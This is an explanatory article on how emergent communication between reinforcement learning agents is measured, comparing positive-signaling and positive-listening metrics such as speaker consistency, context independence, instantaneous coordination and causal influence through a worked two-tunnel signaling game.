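# Positive signaling and positive listening: measuring communication between reinforcement learning agents

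## How learning agents come to communicate, and two ways to measure it

Emergent communication is the study of how artificial agents that can send each other signals develop a shared code that nobody programmed into them. The standard example is a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One player sees something that the other cannot and sends a signal with no fixed meaning, and both gain if the other player then does the right thing. Early computer simulations of such games mostly used hand-built agents. *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), dates an upsurge in research to the years 2016 to 2018, when researchers turned to agents that learn by reinforcement. Researchers can easily record thousands of symbols exchanged by such agents, but it is hard to know whether any of them matter. They therefore test separately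 whether the messages depend on anything at the sender's end and whether they change anything at the receiver's.

### Agents, rewards and a free channel

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns from the consequences of its own choices. At each step it observes whatever part of the situation its inputs cover, picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal defines the agent's goal. Training raises the probability of actions that led to high reward and lowers the probability of the others, without telling the agent which action was correct.

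When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward may depend on what the others do, while each observes only part of it. A designer can let an agent send messages by giving it a second kind of action. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate environment actions, which directly affect the world and the rewards, from communication actions, which only appear in another agent's next observation. If sending a message carries no penalty, the messages are cheap talk, a term from economics. The sender is the speaker, and the agent that receives the message before acting is the listener. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, stress that the symbols have no meanings or rules of use until the agents have played for a while.

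### The two-tunnel game

A very small game is enough to show the main ideas. Treasure lies in the left or the right tunnel, with probability one half each, afresh every round. The speaker sees which, and sends one of two symbols, A or B. The listener cannot see the treasure; it receives the symbol and enters a tunnel. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the listener finds the treasure and 0 if it does not. The speaker also makes a move of its own each round, a step to the left or the right that the listener cannot see and that earns nothing. (The step looks pointless, and for the reward it is, but some measures score a speaker by its own actions, so it needs one.)

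Without the idle step, this is the smallest of Lewis's games, which Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, calls the atomic 2-game. It has two perfect codes, one that pairs A with left and B with right and one that does the reverse, and the rules favor neither.

Very crude learners can find one of them. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) describe players who choose by drawing balls from urns. The speaker has one urn for each place the treasure can be, filled with balls marked A and B. The listener has one urn for each symbol, filled with balls marked left and right. Each player draws from the urn that fits its situation, acts on the mark and puts the ball back. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind it drew. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, the listener succeeds half the time in the first round.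 Suppose that in that round the treasure is on the left, the speaker draws A, and the listener goes left. The next time the treasure is on the left, the speaker sends A with probability 2/3, and on receiving A the listener goes left with probability 2/3. The chance of success in the second round is 37/72, or about 51.4%. The gain is small, but it makes further successes of the same kind more likely, and those add more of the same balls. Hu and colleagues credit Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov (2009) with the proof that, for two states, two signals and two acts, the process ends in a one-to-one code. With more states this is no longer guaranteed, and the players can settle permanently on a code in which one symbol covers several states.

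Neural networks in richer games often fail to start communicating. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens. The speaker sends random symbols, the listener ignores them, and neither has much to gain from changing alone. In one game, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener must name the sum of that digit and one of its own. Agents that ignore the channel can earn an average reward of 0.1. With ordinary training, none of 50 runs got past 0.2. When Eccles and colleagues added training terms that push the speaker to vary its messages with its situation and the listener to vary its actions with the messages, all 50 runs got past 0.2.

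### Bits, correlations and interventions

To say how much a symbol has to do with the treasure, researchers borrow two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Treasure that is equally likely on either side has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Now suppose the agents have learned for a while, imperfectly, and that over many rounds the combinations occur with these frequencies:

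| | Symbol A | Symbol B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Treasure right | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Given symbol A, the treasure is on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2, and the entropy of that pair is 0.722 bits. Symbol B leaves the same uncertainty. Mutual information is the average reduction, here 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The general formula gives the same answer straight from the cells of the table:

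I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The two large cells contribute 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.271 each, and the two small ones 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = −0.132 each. A speaker that picks the matching symbol four times in five therefore transmits 0.278 bits, little more than a quarter of the one bit available. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 0.278 bits becomes 0.193 nats. Lowe and colleagues report their figures in nats, so four equally likely messages have an entropy of 1.386 nats, which is equal to 2 bits.

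Mutual information measures association, so it doesn't show whether one variable influences the other. Suppose a fault in the two-tunnel game lets the listener glimpse the treasure. Whenever the treasure is on the left, the speaker sends A and the listener goes left. The symbol and the chosen tunnel share a full bit of mutual information, but the listener may be ignoring the symbol. To find out, the experimenter intervenes by swapping A for B, leaving the treasure and everything else unchanged, and checks whether the listener's probabilities of choosing each tunnel change.

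Eccles and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in Treasure Hunt, a larger game similar to the two-tunnel one. One agent can find the treasure but never reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search four tunnels. The two exchange one of five symbols at every step. After 100 frames, the experimenters overrode the channel between trained agents with a constant symbol, the one most strongly associated with a particular tunnel. In a typical pair, the searching agent then took about 36 steps on average to get near the bottom of that tunnel, compared with about 101 when the channel was left alone. Lowe and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, first changing the situation to see how the message responds, then changing the message to see what follows.

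### Reward as a sign of communication

Most papers before 2019 used a simpler test, which was to add a channel and check whether the agents earned more. This works well in the two-tunnel game because a listener with no information finds the treasure half the time whatever its policy, so only the symbols can raise the long-run average above 0.5. With the code in the table, a listener that always follows the symbol earns 0.8 on average.

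Lowe and colleagues accept reward as an adequate measure of communication in games where the agents only send and receive signals. Their standard example is the referential game. The speaker receives two pictures, one of them marked as the target, and sends a symbol; the listener must then pick out the target. The agents need a code to succeed, but their success reveals little about what the symbols mean. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2018 experiment in which Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on photographs of some 500 kinds of object and then tested them on blobs of random noise. The agents did nearly as well on the noise, so their symbols can hardly have been words for "dog" or "car".

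When agents act on the world as well as communicate, reward is an ambiguous measure of communication. One algorithm may earn more than another because its agents move better, even if they communicate no differently. Agents may also coordinate through a learned habit, as drivers do by keeping to one side of the road, so that a working channel adds nothing to the score. Cutting the channel after training and watching the reward fall is no better, since neural networks tend to fail on unfamiliar input, and an empty channel is unfamiliar to them. Lowe and colleagues advise training one set of agents with a channel and another without. But Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the extra network capacity that comes with a channel might help learning even if the messages carry no information. A cleaner control keeps the channel and replaces every message with a random one throughout training. Lowe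 and colleagues did this with pairs of agents playing small payoff games. In the smallest games, average reward was 1.42 with random messages and 1.43 with real ones, so the channel had not helped the agents.

In Treasure Hunt, the threshold for communication can't be calculated directly, so Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents without communication and used the best final reward among them, 13. With a channel and ordinary training, 28% of runs exceeded it. This is decent evidence that the agents communicated some information in those runs, but poor evidence of how much. Even in a typical run from their best training method, the agent that could see the treasure reported on only one tunnel and left its partner to search the rest.

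Researchers have continued to use reward gain as a stand-in for listening. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), adding a channel changed average reward in one game by −0.030 (±0.155) for ordinarily trained agents, and by 0.807 (±0.185) for agents whose messages had to encode what they observed. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quantifies listening by the same kind of gain. Lowe and colleagues hold that a gain from adding a channel is sufficient evidence of communication and that researchers should always measure it, but they also ask for finer measures.

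### The two definitions

Their proposal starts from two prerequisites for communication, one for each end of the channel.

A speaking agent exhibits positive signaling if the sequence of messages it sends over an episode, m̄ = (m₀, m₁, …, m_T), is statistically dependent on either the sequence of its observations, ō, or the sequence of its actions, ā. Two sequences are statistically dependent if their mutual information is greater than zero.

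Positive listening concerns the receiving agent, with policy π and observation o. The agent exhibits positive listening if there exists some message m, generated by another agent, for which

‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖_τ > 0

The bold zero is the zero vector, an input with no symbol in it. The double bars with the subscript τ stand for a distance between the trajectories, or sequences of events, expected when the agent follows its policy from each input. Cope and Schoots (2021) offer a simpler version in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, where the listener's policy must give a different output for the message than for a special silence message.

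The definition of positive signaling requires an association in the observed data, while the definition of positive listening involves an intervention because it compares what the listener would do under two different inputs.

Lowe and colleagues call both definitions "very loose" and expect most agents that can communicate to meet them to some degree. In the two-tunnel game, a speaker that sends A with probability 0.51 when the treasure is on the left and 0.49 when it is on the right exhibits positive signaling, though its messages carry only about 0.0003 bits of information about the treasure's location. A listener that goes left with probability 0.50 in silence and 0.51 after A exhibits positive listening. Neither definition requires the communication to be useful. A speaker that takes its idle step at random and announces the step exhibits positive signaling because its messages depend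 perfectly on its own actions, even though they carry no information about the treasure. A listener that reliably enters the wrong tunnel also meets the definition of positive listening. Cope and Schoots call positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and tighten it by requiring the listener's response to a message to differ from its response to at least s other messages, where the researcher chooses s.

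Lowe and colleagues use "positive signaling" and "positive listening" mainly to sort measures into two families, and then ask how much of each occurs. The division was made for small networks but has since been used with large language models. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had agents built on four such models send each other only strings of numbers before playing strategic games. The numbers were far from random, but Buscemi and colleagues did not count this as communication until they had separately tested whether the receivers' choices depended on the numbers.

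### A report or an instruction

Suppose the two agents of the tunnel game reach a perfect code, with A for left and B for right. The symbol then carries one bit about the treasure's location and one bit about the tunnel the listener enters, and the reward is 1 every round. A could equally be a report, "the treasure is on the left", or an instruction, "go left". The difference would matter if the listener's reward depended on avoiding the treasure, because a report would still help the listener, while an instruction would send it the wrong way.

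Freeborn notes that each state in his games has exactly one best act, so it is convenient to treat information about acts as information about the state, but he warns that the two still need to be tracked separately. Lowe and colleagues make a similar distinction for the speaker, who might send a message to share an observation or to get another agent to do something, and they call for new metrics to evaluate such cases. In every round of the tunnel game, an agent would send the same symbol whether it meant "the treasure is on the left" or "go left," so high signaling and listening scores are consistent with either meaning.

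## Measures of positive signaling

Researchers measure positive signaling by comparing a speaker's messages with either its observations or its actions. The definition allows either comparison, but the same speaker can get the maximum score on one measure and zero on another.

### Speaker consistency

Speaker consistency (SC) compares the messages with the speaker's own actions. Lowe and colleagues define it as the mutual information between the message a speaker sends and the action it takes next:

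SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

To estimate p(a, m), the joint probability of action a and message m, the experimenter runs trained agents through many test games, counts the games in which each message and action occur together, and divides each count by the total number of games.

In the two-tunnel game, the speaker's own action is its idle step. If the speaker reports the treasure perfectly, with A for left and B for right, but steps at random, each of the four combinations of symbol and step occurs with frequency 0.25. This equals 0.5 × 0.5, so every logarithm is log 1 and SC is 0, even though a listener that knows the code finds the treasure every round. If the speaker instead steps to the side its symbol stands for, only two combinations occur, each with frequency 0.5. Each contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5, so SC rises to 1 bit, although the messages and the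 listener's success are unchanged.

The speaker that tosses a coin for its step and announces the result also scores 1 bit. Its symbol A means something like "I am about to step left", so it announces the speaker's intention rather than reporting an observation or telling the listener what to do. SC detects such announcements, which can be valuable in the payoff games that Lowe and colleagues used. Each agent's reward in those games depends on what both agents do, so a listener that knows its partner's next move can choose the best reply. SC suits those games much better than the tunnel game.

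Lowe and colleagues consider a positive SC sufficient but not necessary for positive signaling, because a speaker may be communicating its past observations or actions. They also warn that their version covers only the very next action, so it could miss a message about a plan several steps ahead. They consider it an advantage that SC is 0 for an agent that does the same thing whatever it observes.

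### The normalized version

The name and the idea come from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who trained groups of five agents on games about harvesting apples. They wanted a score for how close a speaker comes to a one-to-one match between its actions and its symbols. If an agent always emits the same symbol while it cleans the river, for example, the score should be high. They describe it as a normalized score between 0 and 1, and print this formula:

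Σₖ ½ [ Σₘ (1 − H(aₖ | m) / H_max) + Σₐ (1 − H(mₖ | a) / H_max) ]

Here k runs over the agents, H(aₖ | m) is the entropy of agent k's action when its symbol is m, and H(mₖ | a) is the entropy of its symbol when its action is a. H_max is the largest entropy possible with that number of actions or symbols. Each term in round brackets is 1 when the symbol determines the action (or the action determines the symbol) and 0 when all actions are equally likely given the symbol (or all symbols are equally likely given the action).

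The formula as printed can give scores above 1. In the tunnel game, a speaker whose steps always match its symbols scores 1 for each of two symbols and 1 for each of two actions, and half of that total is 2. Scores can go higher in games with more symbols, actions or agents. In one of the apple games the best-performing agents had nine symbols, so the symbol terms alone could add up to 4.5 per agent and 22.5 for the group of five. Presumably Jaques and colleagues divided by the numbers of symbols, actions and agents when they computed their scores, but the printed formula omits these divisions. With them restored, the perfectly matched speaker scores 1, and a speaker whose step matches its symbol four times in five scores 0.278, the same as its mutual information in bits.

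That agreement depends on both steps being equally common. Suppose the speaker steps left in 99 rounds out of 100 and picks its symbols at random. The messages carry no information about the step, so the mutual information is 0. But the entropy of the step is only 0.081 bits after either symbol, so each symbol term is 0.919 and the normalized score is 0.46. The symbol half of the formula is high whenever the action is predictable, whether or not the message helps to predict it. Lowe and colleagues call this measure a normalized version of their own, which is a little generous, since it can be positive when theirs is 0. Jaques and colleagues found higher scores in agents rewarded for influencing others than in ordinarily trained agents. That comparison is reliable only if both groups varied their actions to about the same extent.

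A third formula is also called speaker consistency (SC). Peters and colleagues use the term first for the mutual information between a message and the speaker's whole history of states and actions, and then for the formula of Lowe and colleagues. Anyone comparing SC across papers has to check which formula the experimenters computed.

### Context independence

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, took the other route and compared messages with what the speaker has to convey. Their speaker sees a goal, such as collecting two yellow blocks, and sends a string of symbols to a listener that must carry it out in a small grid world. The goal is made up of concepts: a color, a number and a type of mission. Context independence measures how closely the concepts and the symbols pair off, one to one:

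CI = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(m_c | c) · p(c | m_c)

For each concept c, m_c is the symbol that most strongly indicates c. The score multiplies the probability that c produces m_c by the probability that m_c indicates c, then averages over the concepts in C. A perfect code scores 1. Because a string has several symbols and a goal has several concepts, Bogin and colleagues first had to match symbols to concepts. They ran 1,000 episodes and applied IBM model 1, a machine-translation method that learns which words correspond across two languages.

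One of their codes had a fairly high score of 0.74. Yellow was usually 7 and red 2, while "one" was 6, "two" was 0 and "three" was 3, so two yellow blocks were 7, 0. Some phrases were irregular. For example, three gray blocks were a single symbol, 1, unrelated to the usual symbols for gray or three.

A speaker can score low on context independence even when the listener understands its messages. For comparison, Bogin and colleagues built an artificial speaker that gave every goal its own fixed random string. In the collecting mission, with up to eight colors and three numbers, listeners learned these strings and solved nearly every test. The speaker's context independence was between 0.09 and 0.17, against 0.01 to 0.03 for a speaker that sent random strings. The measure rewards words that a speaker can reuse in new combinations, which is what Bogin and colleagues wanted, so a low value is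 poor evidence that the speaker isn't signaling.

Context independence also penalizes synonyms, as Lowe and colleagues point out. Suppose the tunnel speaker has two extra symbols, and sends A or C at random when the treasure is on the left and B or D when it is on the right. The listener can still tell where the treasure is, but the speaker now sends any particular symbol for a given position only half the time, so context independence falls from 1 to 0.5.

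The bottom of the scale is not 0 either. A speaker that sends A and B at random in the tunnel game scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the payoff games of Lowe and colleagues, random messages scored 0.137 with four messages and two actions, and 0.021 with ten messages and eight actions. Bogin and colleagues therefore warn that scores can be compared only between setups with the same number of symbols and concepts.

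### Message entropy and what it leaves out

Some researchers report a simpler measure, the entropy of the speaker's messages for a given input. This entropy is 0 if the speaker always sends the same message for the same input. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review, describes a low value as a sign of "some kind of communication protocol".

Lowe and colleagues disagree, because a speaker that sends A in every round, whatever it sees and does, has an entropy of 0, the same as the perfect reporter. So low entropy doesn't establish positive signaling. High entropy doesn't rule it out either, because the speaker with synonyms has 1 bit of entropy for each treasure position and still reports the position perfectly. Entropy also doesn't measure positive listening, since it is calculated only from the speaker's messages. Lowe and colleagues keep it as a tool for diagnosing what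 a policy is doing.

The missing ingredient is whether the messages differ between inputs. A speaker signals to the extent that its messages vary overall but stay predictable once the input is known. Subtracting one entropy from the other gives mutual information, and Eccles and colleagues use it in this form:

I(mₜ; xₜ) = H(mₜ) − H(mₜ | xₜ)

Here mₜ is the message at step t, and xₜ is the speaker's trajectory, meaning everything it has observed, done and received up to that moment. For the constant speaker this is 0 − 0, for the perfect reporter 1 − 0 and for a speaker that sends random symbols 1 − 1. (Their training term for speakers is built on this quantity.)

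In a single round of the tunnel game, the trajectory is just the treasure's position, so the measure is the information the symbol carries about that position. The table compares it with the other measures for five speakers. Entropies and information values are in bits, SC is in its mutual information form, and the concepts for context independence are the two treasure positions.

| Speaker | SC | Message entropy, given the treasure | Message–trajectory information | Context independence |
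|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the treasure, steps at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the treasure, steps to the same side | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps at random and announces the step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always sends A, steps at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reports the treasure with synonyms, steps at random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Context independence is the same for the speaker that always sends A and the one that reports perfectly with synonyms. Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient for positive signaling, but that can hold only for scores above 1 divided by the number of concepts, which is the score a constant speaker would get.

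Message–trajectory information correctly identifies the three reporters. It is 0 for the announced step because the trajectory ends at the latest observation, before the speaker tosses its coin. If the speaker had chosen its step based on something it had seen, the announcement would have counted as positive signaling.

The measure's weakness is that it treats everything in the trajectory alike, though Eccles and colleagues caution that much of the information about an agent's state doesn't help with the task. In their digit game, identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, but the speaker's 20 symbols can carry up to log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. A speaker that used the spare symbols to signal how thick the pen strokes are could reach that maximum, scoring one bit higher than a speaker that only named the digit.

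### Predicting actions with a classifier

All of these measures need a probability for each message, which is easy to obtain for four symbols but impractical for billions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* because they compared three kinds of message: a single symbol from a list, a string of binary digits, and a vector of real numbers. A string of 32 binary digits allows more than four billion messages.

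Li and colleagues trained four agents as predators chasing prey on a 7 × 7 grid. At least two predators had to close in on a prey to capture it, and they couldn't see one another. After training, the researchers used recorded games to train a small neural network, the classifier, to guess an agent's action from the message that agent had sent. More accurate guesses indicated stronger positive signaling. For positive listening, they trained a second classifier to guess an agent's action from the messages it had received. Each agent received a weighted sum of all the messages, including its own, so they first removed its own share from the sum.

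Real-valued messages gave better predictions of the speaker's action than any other type except 32-digit binary strings, and single symbols gave the worst. The shortest binary strings did far worse than real-valued messages, but the gap narrowed as the strings lengthened. For listening, longer messages and larger vocabularies generally gave better predictions.

When applied to the speaker, the method has the same limitation as SC because it predicts only actions. In the tunnel game, it would predict the perfect reporter's steps no better than chance if those steps were random. Li and colleagues define positive signaling by observations as well as actions, and they checked the observations informally. They drew a map that placed similar observations close together, colored each point by the message the agent had sent, and found that neighboring observations tended to share a message. Over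 only 20 games, a person who used this map to choose one predator's messages did slightly worse than the trained agent but better than random messages.

Some of the speaker's predictability also comes from the network's architecture. In Li and colleagues' network, the layers that choose an agent's action take as input the same raw scores that produce its message, so the two are almost certain to be linked, whether or not the message affects other agents. Lowe and colleagues had already found high speaker consistency (SC) between agents that ignored each other's messages.

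The listener's classifier involves no intervention, so it can't show that the messages caused anything. It would give a perfect score to the listener that glimpses the treasure and ignores the symbol.

The accuracy of predicting a speaker's action from its message is also a crude measure of positive signaling. An agent that steps left 90% of the time can be predicted with 90% accuracy without any message, and a message can carry information about the action without improving the guesses. Suppose the speaker steps left 90% of the time after sending A and 60% of the time after sending B, and sends the two symbols equally often. The best guess is "left" in either case, so accuracy is 75% with or without the message, but the mutual information between message and action is 0.09 bits.

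### Scores that are too high because the sample is small

An experimenter has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of games. Putting the observed frequencies straight into the formula overestimates mutual information on average. For example, suppose a tunnel speaker sends random symbols and steps at random, and the experimenter watches it for two rounds. With probability 1/4, both the symbols and the steps differ between the rounds, so they match up perfectly and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. Chance patterns can only push the estimate up here, because it can't go below zero.

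The size of the error follows from a simpler fact about entropy. With K possible values and n samples, the estimated entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/2n nats, as *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives. Mutual information is the entropy of the messages plus the entropy of the actions minus the entropy of the two together. With r messages and s actions, the joint table has rs cells, so its entropy has the largest shortfall, and this is the one that the formula subtracts. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) adds up the three errors:

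−(r − 1)/2n − (s − 1)/2n + (rs − 1)/2n = (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n

Lowe and colleagues computed SC for random messages in three sizes of payoff game, with 1,000 test games for each trained pair. The true value is 0, so whatever they found should be bias:

| Messages | Actions | SC of random messages (nats) | Bias formula, n = 1,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.0075 |
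| 10 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.0315 |

In the first two rows, the formula matches the measured values as closely as the rounding allows. In the last row, it predicts about twice what Lowe and colleagues found. The agents' actions might explain the gap. If the agents in the largest games regularly used only four or five of their eight actions, the formula would give between 0.0135 and 0.018. This is a guess, and a count of how often the agents chose each action would settle it. The messages are a less likely cause, because the entropy of the ten random messages was 2.298 nats, 0.005 below the maximum of 2.303, which is almost exactly the shortfall expected from 1,000 evenly spread messages.

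The bias is small compared with the scores of the trained speakers in these games, which ranged from 0.187 to 0.541 nats, but it becomes serious when the signal is weak. The tunnel speaker that favors the matching symbol by only 0.51 to 0.49 transmits about 0.0003 bits. For a table with two rows and two columns, the bias is about 0.72/n bits, so with fewer than 2,500 rounds of data from this speaker, the expected bias is larger than the signal.

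The obvious remedy is to subtract the formula's value from the estimate. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) treats this correction as standard, but the correction works only with plenty of data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to tables of neural network activity. With many samples relative to the table's size, the average correction was 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. With few, it averaged 3.739 bits, and corrected values fell as low as −3.169 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

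Long messages make the estimate of mutual information even less reliable. If every message in the sample is unique, each one seems to determine the action that went with it, and the estimate equals the full entropy of the actions even if the speaker chooses messages at random. A classifier is safer, provided the experimenter tests it on games it did not see in training, where memorizing messages doesn't help. Comparing the score with that of random messages, as Lowe and colleagues did, is sensible with any of these measures.

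The bias can also be downward. Eccles and colleagues avoid counting messages by reading the speaker's message probabilities from its policy, and they average these over a batch of games to estimate H(mₜ). A small batch covers too few situations, so the speaker's messages look less varied than they are. With batches of two rounds, the treasure is on the same side both times in half of the batches. The estimate for the perfect tunnel reporter is 0 in those batches and 1 bit in the others, so it averages 0.5 bits even though the speaker transmits 1 bit.

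## Measures of positive listening

A listener exhibits positive listening if its behavior changes with the message it receives. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the field and found only one measure designed to capture this, instantaneous coordination. They proposed replacing it with the causal influence of communication. Several versions of causal influence now exist, and they give different results even for the two-tunnel game.

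### Instantaneous coordination

Instantaneous coordination (IC) is the mutual information between a speaker's message and the listener's next action. The experimenter estimates it from test games in the same way as speaker consistency, but counts the listener's actions instead of the speaker's. In the tunnel game, an obedient listener always goes left after A and right after B. If the speaker reports the treasure correctly, the pairs (A, left) and (B, right) each make up half of the rounds, and IC is 1 bit. IC is also 1 bit if the speaker chooses its symbol by tossing a coin, because the listener still follows the symbol.

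Jaques and colleagues introduced instantaneous coordination (IC) for their apple games, in which five agents each send a symbol at every step. They averaged IC over all steps and then kept the score of the best-coordinated pair. Five agents make 20 ordered pairs, and the highest of 20 noisy estimates tends to be too high. They also point out that IC covers only two consecutive steps, so it can't capture a message that takes several symbols.

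IC can be 0 for a listener that pays close attention. Lowe and colleagues show this with a payoff game in which two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. The payoffs are new random numbers every round, and both agents can see them. The speaker truthfully announces its action, and the listener picks the best reply. For each of the speaker's actions, either reply is equally likely to be the better one, so four cases are equally common:

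| Case | Best reply to "I will play 1" | Best reply to "I will play 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pays | 1 | 2 |
| Mismatching pays | 2 | 1 |
| Action 1 always pays | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 always pays | 2 | 2 |

Over many rounds, the listener plays action 1 half the time after each message. All four combinations of message and action are equally frequent, so IC is 0. Yet in the first two cases, which make up half of the rounds, swapping the message would reverse the listener's choice. IC does not detect this because it pools all the rounds and leaves out the payoffs.

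Something similar may have happened in the apple games. Agents rewarded for influencing others showed high IC only at the steps where their influence was at least average, and influence was above average at fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues conclude that listeners respond selectively, when a message is useful to them. That is plausible, but messages and actions are more likely to match at steps chosen for high influence, so some of the rise in IC comes from the selection.

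IC can also be high when the message has no effect on the listener. In the faulty version of the tunnel game, IC is 1 bit even though the listener glimpses the treasure and ignores the symbol.

### One-step causal influence

The causal influence of communication (CIC) deals with both problems by comparing the listener's responses to different messages in the same situation. Lowe and colleagues took the name from Jaques and colleagues, who had developed a similar quantity at about the same time and used it as a training reward.

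For each test game, the experimenter generates a situation and keeps it fixed. The speaker's network supplies p(m), the probability of each possible message. The experimenter then feeds the listener every possible message in turn, including the ones the speaker did not send, and reads off π(a | o, m), the listener's probability of each action given its observation o and the message m. Averaging these responses, with p(m) as the weights, gives the listener's average policy:

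p(a) = Σₘ p(m) π(a | o, m)

The one-step CIC for that game is

CIC = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ π(a | o, m) log [ π(a | o, m) / p(a) ]

and the final score is the mean over all test games. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the listener's response to one message with its average response.

Suppose the tunnel speaker sends A or B with equal probability, and the listener goes left with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. Overall, the listener goes left half the time. Each message contributes 0.5 × [0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5)] = 0.139 bits, so CIC is 0.278 bits. CIC would be 1 bit if the listener always went left after A and right after B, and 0 if it ignored the symbols.

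The probabilities come directly from the two networks, so the experimenter doesn't have to count messages and actions and avoids the small-sample bias of the counting measures. However, the experimenter must be able to run the listener on messages that nobody sent, so recorded games aren't enough.

### What the experimenter must hold fixed

If something other than the message affects both the message and the listener's action, the message and action will vary together even if the listener ignores the message. Statisticians call such a connection a back-door path. In the faulty tunnel game, the treasure's position affects both the symbol and the listener's choice. Fixing the treasure on the left closes the path. The listener then goes left after either symbol, and CIC is 0.

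Lowe and colleagues therefore warn that the calculation must condition on every variable that can affect the listener's action. This is easy in their payoff games because each round is independent of the last. In longer games, the listener's memory can also affect its action. Suppose the treasure stays put for two steps, the speaker repeats its symbol, and the listener's second action depends only on the symbol it remembers from the first step. The second symbol and the second action will match perfectly, although changing the second symbol alone would not change the action.

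The agents that Jaques and colleagues trained had a memory, a set of internal numbers that the network updates at each step. The researchers hold this memory and the listener's view of the game fixed to work out what the listener would have done at one recorded moment if a single thing had been different. They can do this because they built the networks, know all the inputs and can store their values at every step. They distinguish this counterfactual calculation from an ordinary intervention, which estimates the average effect of a change.

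Measuring how one message affects the listener's action also requires deciding how to treat the listener's own message. In the payoff games, the agents speak in turn before acting, and each agent's action depends on both messages. The agent that speaks second may choose its message in response to the first. The total effect of the first message includes any effect it has through this reply, and holding the reply fixed isolates the direct effect. Lowe and colleagues' published algorithm omits the listener's own message, so it doesn't settle which effect to measure.

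### How much each message counts

CIC also depends on the weights p(m), which the two papers that introduced it define differently. In the algorithm of Lowe and colleagues, p(m) is the speaker's probability of sending m given its own observation. In the main equation of Jaques and colleagues, p(m) is the probability of m given the listener's state, or how likely m would seem to someone who knew only what the listener knows. These can be called speaker weighting and listener weighting.

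The tunnel game shows how much the choice matters. In this example, the listener is again obedient, and the speaker sends the wrong symbol with a fixed probability. The figures below are calculated from the two formulas and appear in neither paper.

When the error rate is 10% and the treasure is on the left, the speaker sends A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. With speaker weighting, the listener's average policy therefore goes left with probability 0.9. The listener always goes left after A, which is close to the average policy and contributes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.137 bits. Its response to B is far from the average and contributes 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.332 bits. CIC is the sum, 0.469 bits, and most of it comes from the speaker's mistakes.

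Listener weighting gives A and B equal probability because the listener can't see the treasure. The listener's average policy is to go left half the time, but each symbol makes its direction certain, so CIC is 1 bit.

| Speaker's error rate | Information about the treasure (bits) | Average reward | IC (bits) | CIC, speaker weighting (bits) | CIC, listener weighting (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
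| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The listener follows the same rule in all three rows. With speaker weighting, CIC measures how much the message reveals about the listener's action to somebody who already knows what the speaker saw. If the speaker is reliable, that person can predict the message and learns nothing more from it. CIC is therefore 0 for the pair that communicates perfectly and reaches its maximum when the symbols are pure noise. For an obedient listener, CIC equals the entropy of the speaker's messages given the treasure, so in this game CIC and the information the messages carry about the treasure always add up to 1 bit.

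More generally, CIC with speaker weighting can never exceed the entropy of the speaker's messages for a given observation. This limit probably mattered little in the payoff games, because the trained speakers there were still quite random. With four messages, their average entropy was 1.116 nats, against a maximum of 1.386. But if a speaker nearly always sends the same message for a given observation, CIC must be close to zero, however strongly the listener responds to messages.

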